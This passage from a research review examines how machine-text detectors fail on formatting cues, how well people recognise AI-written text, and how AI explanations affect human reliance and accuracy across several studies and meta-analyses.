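reliance = share of correct decisions reversed by human formatting − share reversed by machine formatting

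For one public detector, which its developers had trained to recognise ChatGPT's answers, the share of reversed decisions was between 42 and 58 per cent on the three sets of abstracts. Human formatting also lowered its average machine score by 0.20 to 0.27 more than the control did. The paper's opening summary gives 20 to 27 per cent as the share of reversed decisions, but the detailed results give that range for the fall in the score. The detector had originally recognised only 32 to 44 per cent of the machine abstracts, so the reversals involved a fairly small group of texts.

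Another collection served as a check because its machine texts were the ones with line breaks. There, the formatting typical of machine texts reversed 42 per cent of the detector's correct decisions, and the formatting typical of human texts reversed 8 per cent. The detector evidently treated line breaks as a sign of a human author wherever they appeared. Another detector, RADAR, was almost unaffected by formatting on the three sets of abstracts.

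A heatmap could easily hide this flaw, since a line break has no word to colour. The heatmap would still colour the highest-scoring words, and a user might find them convincing. A list of named features would reveal the flaw if it included line breaks, and so would a test that changes only the layout. Voznyuk and Grabovoy ran these checks themselves but did not test whether ordinary users would notice the flaw.

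Once developers know about such a cue, they can remove it. When the researchers trained a detector on the original abstracts, it scored at least 0.995 on similar abstracts, but on four collections without the cue it gave every text the same label. After they removed the formatting differences from the training data, the detector's average score on those collections rose from 0.33 to 0.65. Flawed test collections may also help explain why published results disagree so much. Creo and Ranganath list four AUCs for the detector Fast-DetectGPT, ranging from 0.99 in the paper that introduced it to 0.46 in a later one.

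### Who can recognise machine text

An explanation has to help readers identify machine-written text better than they can alone, and published estimates of their unaided accuracy range from chance to nearly perfect. The studies differ in who read the texts, how long the texts were and whether readers had two texts to compare.

*Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) concludes that people cannot reliably recognise machine-written news. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2025) found that specialists usually can. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025) compared people with and without experience of writing with language models. *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people improve when they learn the right answers.

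| Study | Readers | Texts | Newest generator | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loth and colleagues | 1,054 online participants | Single news fragments | GPT-4o | About chance |
| Milička and colleagues | 254 Czech speakers | Pairs of about 100 words | GPT-4o | 55% correct without feedback, 65% with it |
| Russell and colleagues, inexperienced readers | 4 people | Single articles of up to 1,000 words | GPT-4o | Caught 57% of machine articles, wrongly flagged 52% of human ones |
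| Russell and colleagues, experienced readers | 5 people | The same kind of article | o1-Pro | Majority right on 299 of 300 |
| Wang and colleagues | 19 native speakers who study language models | Mostly pairs, 9 languages | GPT-4o and others of its time | 87.6% correct on average |

The reader's experience appears to matter most. In the first experiment by Russell and colleagues, experienced and inexperienced readers read the same 60 articles, half of them written by GPT-4o. The experienced readers caught 93 per cent of the machine articles and wrongly flagged about 4 per cent of the human ones, while the inexperienced readers did little better than chance. The inexperienced readers were nearly as confident, rating their certainty at 4.0 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.4 for the experienced readers.

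The relevant experience seems to be writing and editing with language models. The inexperienced group included people who used these models for other purposes, and among the Czech speakers, how often someone used AI did not predict their accuracy. Russell and colleagues found one person who did exceptionally well, then recruited four more with similar backgrounds. These five were not a random sample of frequent users, and the average frequent user may do worse.

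The figure of 299 out of 300 is also a panel's result, and its five members were individually about 91 per cent accurate, averaged over human and machine articles. If five people are each right 90 per cent of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, a majority of them will be right 99.1 per cent of the time, so a panel can be nearly perfect even if its members are not. One member, who took slang and contractions as signs of a human author, did much worse than the rest. This person caught 17 per cent of the articles by OpenAI's o1-Pro, and none when the researchers had instructed o1-Pro to avoid the usual signs of machine writing. A teacher judging an essay alone might be as unreliable as that person without knowing it.

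Longer texts give readers more evidence to judge by. In the study by Wang and colleagues, accuracy was about 50 per cent for Arabic tweets, compared with 93 and 100 per cent for two sets of Arabic news. Subject matter also affected accuracy, which was 51 per cent for Vietnamese Wikipedia passages and 80 per cent for Vietnamese news. The average of 87.6 per cent therefore combines some very easy tasks with some that the specialists could not do. Many of the collections also had a single judge.

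Most of these specialists saw a human text beside a machine text and had to decide which was which. That is easier than judging a single text, because the reader only has to notice which of the two looks more like a machine's work. A teacher with one essay cannot make that comparison. But seeing texts in pairs is not enough to make people accurate, since the Czech speakers also saw pairs and scored only 55 per cent without feedback.

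The study by Loth and colleagues is weaker evidence than its 2,318 judgements suggest, because about 98 per cent of the items were machine-written. That leaves roughly 46 judgements of human texts for comparison, so the researchers could have missed a modest ability to tell the two apart. The stronger evidence is that people's average ratings for each model stayed near the middle of the scale from machine to human, even though nearly everything they read came from a machine. It is puzzling that the researchers report everyone judged at least five items, since 2,318 judgements from 1,054 people is only about two each.

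Loth and colleagues separated authorship from truth. Participants rated on one scale whether a person or a machine had written each fragment, and on another whether the news was legitimate or fake. The collection included true and false items written by both people and machines, so someone who assumed every machine-written item was fake would have made many mistakes.

Newer or larger models are not always harder to recognise. The specialist who judged Italian news identified the human text 88 per cent of the time when the alternative came from a small model adapted to Italian, 99.7 per cent when it came from a much larger Llama model, and 100 per cent when it came from GPT-4o. These models all date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures may not apply to current models.

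Readers could also be allowed to remain undecided. Ji and colleagues had three computer science students sort 200 texts into human, machine and undecided. The students agreed little at first, but after discussing their disagreements, they left 94 texts undecided and classified the other 106 correctly. The undecided group contained 79 of the 100 machine texts, so the students avoided mislabeling human authors' work but missed most of the machine writing.

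### Learning the right signs

The experienced readers mentioned vocabulary in 53 per cent of their explanations, especially words that models overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial". Sentence structure came next, at 36 per cent, including a habit of listing exactly three things. They also noticed quotations that all sounded alike. One reader noticed recurring names, and nearly two-thirds of the GPT-4o articles mentioned someone called Emily or Sarah.

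Inexperienced readers relied on misleading signs. They treated any unusual word as a sign of a machine, although models favour particular words, and they expected people to make fewer grammatical mistakes than models, when in fact people make more. A good explanation could correct such beliefs. But reliable signs can also appear in human writing. When the experienced readers mistook a human's article for a machine's, it was often because the article contained words such as "delve" or "crucial".

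The Czech experiment shows that people can improve without any explanation. Each participant judged 17 pairs of texts, and half learned the correct answer after every pair. Their odds of being right rose by about 5 per cent with each trial, while the other group's did not change significantly. Overall, feedback gave a gain of about 10 points over no feedback. The researchers did not suggest any signs to look for, so participants had to find the useful ones themselves. This kind of training takes less work to provide than the tutorials that Lai and colleagues tested on hotel reviews.

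Feedback also corrected people's confidence. Without it, participants made the most mistakes when they were most certain, and did worse than chance at the highest level of confidence. With feedback, high confidence went with high accuracy. The misplaced confidence arose partly because people tended to assume, mistakenly, that the text they found easier to read was the human one. The odds of a correct answer were nearly eight times as high when that assumption held as when it did not, but feedback reduced this to about three times.

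All the machine texts in the experiment came from GPT-4o, so participants may have learned that model's habits instead of general signs of machine writing. This happened to one experienced reader in the study by Russell and colleagues, who looked mainly for overused words and did not know which ones Anthropic's Claude overuses. That reader caught 80 per cent of Claude's articles, compared with 97 per cent of GPT-4o's. Lists of signs need regular updating for the same reason.

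In *Who's the Author?*, Bao, Baumler and colleagues (2025) tested whether explanations help people with authorship attribution, the task of identifying a text's author from its style. Ninety-five people attempted the task with help from an AI system. A language model produced two kinds of explanation. One used rewritten passages to illustrate a style, and the other gave reasons based on features of the text. Neither improved accuracy, alone or combined with the other.

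The explanations did change how people used the system's advice, and the rewritten passages helped them rely on it appropriately. This can happen without a visible gain in accuracy if the person and the system seldom disagree. People who relied on the advice well tended to want specific kinds of explanation, while those who relied on it badly had more scattered preferences. Showing both explanations together increased overreliance and made people least likely to keep to their own correct answers. If the same holds for detectors, an interface that adds a written summary to a list of features, as NOTAI.AI does, could make a false accusation harder to question.

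## The average effect of explanations and the cost of checking them

Experiments on reviews, claims, reasoning and authorship have given mixed results, partly because each tested a single kind of task with a few displays. Haag's (2026) meta-analysis, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, averages the results of 33 studies from 27 articles. In each study, people sorted cases into categories, such as edible and poisonous mushrooms, and researchers recorded how often they were right.

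Some tasks were much harder than others, so Haag converted every result to a standardised mean difference:

g = (average accuracy with explanations − average accuracy without them) / standard deviation

The standard deviation is roughly how far a typical participant's accuracy lies from the group's average. If it is 10 percentage points, a g of 0.5 means that average accuracy rose by 5 points.

Most of the benefit of explained AI advice seems to come from the advice itself. Compared with no help, AI advice with explanations improved accuracy by 0.52 standard deviations (uncertainty interval 0.28 to 0.76). Compared with advice alone, adding explanations improved accuracy by only 0.09 standard deviations (0.01 to 0.16). If the standard deviation is 10 percentage points, that is 0.9 of a point, or about one more correct answer in every 110 decisions.

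Even 0.09 may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, marking a study down if, for example, the researchers did not describe how they assigned people to groups. Explanations added 0.28 in the studies at high risk, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.05 in those at low risk. Without the high-risk studies, the average fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant. Its margin of error ran from −0.01 to 0.15, which rules out a large average benefit but not a small one.

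The type of explanation made no significant difference. Feature attribution had an effect of 0.11, and similar examples had an effect of 0.07. Counterfactual explanations, which show how the input would have to change for the output to change, had an effect of −0.02. The margins of error for examples and counterfactuals were wide, so a real difference between types could have gone unnoticed.

Explanations typically seem to provide a small benefit. Haag concludes that their effect depends heavily on the circumstances, but five unusual results accounted for most of the variation between studies, and the average effect without them was 0.10. The effect therefore seems more uniform than Haag concludes, although removing extreme results always makes the rest look more alike.

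Only seven of the 27 articles used text, such as hotel reviews or social media posts. The others covered subjects such as loans, reoffending and photographs of bees. Haag also included only the three types of explanation above. These do not include a language model's written arguments, so the averages may not apply to chatbots. He looked only at accuracy, not time or effort.

### When people and the system are equally accurate

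An average near zero can also hide two large effects that cancel out. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found signs of this when they tested whether explanations lead to complementary performance, where a person and a system together do better than either alone. They noted that in earlier experiments the system was usually much more accurate than the participants, so any display that made people defer to it would raise their scores. In one study of income predictions, people were right 65 per cent of the time, the system 75 per cent, and the two together 73 per cent, which was worse than the system alone.

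Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which people and the system were about equally accurate, which leaves more room for each to correct the other. If both are right 80 per cent of the time and their errors are unrelated, at least one is right in 96 per cent of cases, so someone who always knew which to believe would be right that often.

In the experiments, 1,626 people judged whether reviews of beer and books were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law-school entrance test. Some saw the system's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the review or a written argument for the logic question. Some explanations came from the system and others from human experts.

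In Bansal and colleagues' study, every group with AI help achieved complementary performance, but explanations did not significantly improve on showing the system's confidence. Explanations made people more likely to accept the system's answers, whether right or wrong. Accuracy often rose where the system was right and fell where it was wrong, so overall accuracy changed little. If a system is right 80 per cent of the time, a 1-point gain in accuracy where it is right offsets a 4-point loss where it is wrong. Haag summarises the study as showing that explanations improved on AI help alone, which is more favourable than Bansal and colleagues' own conclusion.

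### Checking an answer instead of finding one

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps the person verify the answer. In their view, explanations usually add so little because most of them instead describe how the system arrived at the answer.

Some answers are much quicker to check than to find. Thinking of the right word in a crossword can take ten minutes, but checking a suggested word against the clue and the crossing letters takes seconds. Similarly, if someone asks whether a maze has a way out and the system draws a path, checking whether the path crosses a wall is much quicker than solving the maze.

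A word heatmap rarely offers such a shortcut. In an example from Fok and Weld, a system labels a film review positive and highlights some of its text. The review begins with praise for the special effects but ends by calling the film terrible. A reader has to read the whole review to discover this, which is the work the system was supposed to save. Highlighting can make other answers easier to check. If someone asks where Einstein was born, a highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopedia is enough to confirm that the answer is Ulm.

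Small changes to a task can also make an explanation useless. If the system's path through a maze crosses a wall, the system made a mistake, but the maze may still have a way out. If the question is which of three exits is closest, a path to one of them doesn't answer it. Fok and Weld predict that people would need to see the shortest path to each of the three.

Fok and Weld's main evidence is a table of earlier studies covering 29 tasks. They judged that explanations allowed verification in five of the tasks, and people achieved complementary performance in all five. People achieved it in only three of the other 24. In those three, they also achieved it when shown the system's answer and confidence without an explanation. However, Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, when the results were already known. For example, they judged that written reasons about long texts allowed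 verification in one study, where the reasons were interactive and people did well, but not in another, where the reasons were not interactive and people did not do well. The distinction is reasonable, but a fairer test would classify the explanations before anyone knew the results.

On this view, faithfulness matters little for a single decision. An unfaithful derivation can still confirm an answer, and people may be unable to use a list of a model's numerical weights even though it is faithful. The argument is consistent with the fact-checking study by Warren and colleagues (the user study in Sun's thesis), in which participants preferred evidence to explanations.

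### Mazes with a drawn path

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested a similar idea in five experiments with 731 people in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They argue that overreliance is partly a choice, in which people weigh the effort of checking the AI's advice against what they stand to gain, and accept the advice unchecked when the effort isn't worth it.

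In simplified form, let B be the value of a right answer, p the probability that the advice is right, and c the cost of checking. If checking reveals every mistake and makes the right answer easy to find, it is worthwhile when

c < (1 − p) × B

If a right answer is worth 50 cents and a system is right 80 per cent of the time, checking its answer is worth up to 10 cents of effort. If the system is right 98 per cent of the time, checking is worth at most 1 cent. As a system becomes more accurate, people will therefore have reason to check its answers only if checking takes less effort.

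The argument could explain many of the disappointing results. In one earlier experiment, a system estimated the calories in a meal from a photograph and explained the estimate by listing the ingredients and their calories. Checking the list was about as much work as estimating the total.

Vasconcelos and colleagues used mazes so that they could vary the effort of solving separately from the effort of checking. Participants had to find the real exit out of four. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time, close to the 83.5 per cent that people achieved alone in trials. Some participants also saw the AI's path drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall.

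- **Harder mazes.** The drawn path made no clear difference to overreliance in small and medium mazes. In large ones, where solving the maze was a lot of work, it reduced overreliance, and an exploratory analysis found that it also raised accuracy.
- **Harder explanations.** Some participants received the path as a list of directions, such as "left, up, right", instead of a drawing. They overrelied more than people who saw the drawing, and about as much as people with no explanation.
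- **Obvious mistakes.** When the path turned blue after passing through a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer. Only 15 people saw this version.
- **Higher rewards.** People overrelied less when a right answer earned them 50 cents instead of 1 cent.

In the last experiment, people attached more monetary value to explanations for harder mazes and to explanations that were easier to understand.

These are good demonstrations that explanations can reduce overreliance, but the mazes were unusually favourable to them. Every wrong answer came with a flaw that anyone could see, whereas a chatbot can support a false claim with a consistent argument. The blue path also requires the system to detect its own illegal move, and a real system that could do so would do better to reject the path and search again.

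### Heatmaps for expert inspectors

Some recent experiments found much larger benefits than Haag's average. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) tested heatmaps with people who inspect images for a living. At a Siemens factory, workers looked for defects in 200 pictures of electronic products. All of them saw an AI's quality score, and some also saw a heatmap marking where the defect might be. In a second experiment, 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, again with either an AI's score alone or a score and a heatmap.

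The table shows balanced accuracy, which is the average of a person's accuracy on images with a problem and on images without one.

| | Factory workers, score only | Factory workers, score and heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Right predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
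| Wrong predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

The heatmaps took no significant extra time in either experiment. With them, the factory workers became better at following the AI when it was right and overruling it when it was wrong. This fits the argument about verification, although Fok and Weld generally count heatmaps as explanations that do not allow verification. The workers could look at the marked spot to see whether a component was missing, and they all had a picture of a faultless product for comparison. Highlighted words in a review seldom let a reader check the AI's answer in this way.

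The radiologists' improvement looks more like deference to the AI. They followed more of its correct predictions but overruled fewer of its wrong ones, possibly because a shadow on an X-ray remains ambiguous even when a heatmap highlights it. Both groups with heatmaps scored slightly higher than the AI alone, which reached 95.6 per cent on the products and 82.2 per cent on the X-rays. But neither experiment included people working without AI, so the results do not establish complementary performance.

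### Remedies and what they cost

If people accept advice because checking takes effort, a designer can make them think first, which is called cognitive forcing. The system might ask for the person's own answer before showing its advice, or make them wait for the explanation. In an experiment that Vasconcelos and colleagues describe, cognitive forcing reduced reliance on wrong advice, but also on right advice. People performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least.

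Whether that trade is worthwhile depends partly on how often the system is right. If it is right 95 per cent of the time, overreliance has to fall by 19 percentage points to offset each point lost in reliance on correct advice. Cognitive forcing therefore makes most sense for systems that are often wrong, or for decisions where accepting a wrong answer does far more harm than rejecting a right one.

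Having people answer before they see the AI's advice is also not enough to make explanations useful. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024) compared 274 participants' answers before and after advice. Highlighted features, similar examples, or both together did not improve reliance compared with advice alone. Explanations that included examples increased reliance on wrong advice, although they seemed to make the system's predictions easier to understand.

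Another option is to show only part of an explanation, or to include evidence against the answer. In the maze experiments, 16 people saw a path that stopped where it hit a wall. They overrelied less than people who saw only the answer, but the difference between them and people who saw a complete path was too uncertain to show that leaving out the rest helped. Bansal and colleagues tried highlighting evidence for the alternative answer only when the system's confidence was low. People's agreement with the system seemed to shift in the right direction, but accuracy did not significantly improve. Haag summarises a similar result from an experiment by Reingold and colleagues on deceptive hotel reviews. Highlighting words for and against the system's verdict significantly reduced overreliance but did not significantly change accuracy. The drawback may again be that people reject more good advice.

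Feedback works differently, by letting people learn when to believe the system. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue for it in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, which reanalyses 74 studies from an earlier meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. On average, people and AI together had done worse than the better of the two alone. But a typical study gave people about 30 cases in one session, with no practice and no feedback on whether their answers were right. Only ten of the 74 studies told participants the correct answer after each case.

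Berger and colleagues compared each human–AI combination with the better of the two working alone, again as a standardised mean difference. With explanations but no feedback, the difference was −0.31, clearly worse than the better one alone. With both explanations and feedback, it was +0.30, but the margin of error ran from −0.18 to 0.48. Feedback made no clear difference in studies without explanations. One interpretation is that people can learn from explanations, for example by noticing a kind of argument that often accompanies wrong answers, but only if they find out which answers were wrong.

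That is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. No study in the collection gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so the studies with feedback may have had better results because of their tasks or participants. Only 24 results combined explanations with feedback, compared with 148 that had explanations alone. The Czech experiment on machine-written text assigned feedback at random, but its participants had no AI advice. Everyone in the maze experiments practised with feedback first, so the drawn paths might help untrained people less.

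Feedback also requires someone to know the right answers. A factory can build a training set from products it has already inspected, and a school could do the same with essays whose authors it knows. But people who ask a chatbot about their health may not find out until much later, if ever, whether the answer was right.

### How the choice of measure changes the result

Researchers also disagree about what counts as overreliance. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, ten of the 22 experiments counted every wrong piece of advice that people ended up agreeing with. Ten others used relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, which cover only initial disagreements. The remaining two measured how far the system dominates people's decisions. One such measure, automation bias, compares the odds of giving up a right answer for wrong advice with the odds of keeping it:

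automation bias = [D / (N − D)] / [K / (N − K)]

N is the total number of cases, D is the number in which the person gave up a right answer for wrong advice, and K is the number in which they kept it. A value below 1 means that people kept the right answer more often than they gave it up.

These measures can rank the same two people in opposite orders. Imagine that Ana and Ben each judge 100 claims with advice that is wrong on 20 of them. On those 20, Ana's first answer is right 8 times, and she keeps 6 of those right answers. Ben's first answer is right 16 times, but he keeps only 8 of those right answers. Neither changes a wrong first answer, since the advice agrees with it.

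| Measure | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice in the final answer | 14 of 20 (70%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Relative self-reliance | 6 of 8 (75%) | 8 of 16 (50%) |
| Automation bias | 0.32 | 1.00 |

Ben looks better on the first measure because he knew more to begin with, but Ana is better at resisting wrong advice. Random assignment should give the groups within an experiment similar starting knowledge, so the problem is greatest when someone compares results from different experiments.

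The newer measures require people to answer before seeing the advice. Answering first may make them think harder, so the results may not apply to someone who reads a chatbot's answer before forming an opinion.

Fok and Weld object to judging reliance by how each case turned out. If a person is right 60 per cent of the time and a system 99.999 per cent, accepting the system's advice is sensible even when it turns out to be wrong. They propose asking whether people rely on whichever is more likely to be right, given what they know at the time.

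Relying on a system appropriately also does not guarantee good results. Fok and Weld imagine a system that is right only 10 per cent of the time but whose answers are easy to check. Two people accept only its right answers and solve the other cases themselves, so both rely on it almost perfectly. One person's accuracy rises from 80 per cent alone to 82 per cent with the system, and the other's rises from 50 to 55 per cent. Fok and Weld therefore prefer to judge a person and a system by their overall performance. But overall accuracy can hide overreliance, so researchers need to report reliance as well.
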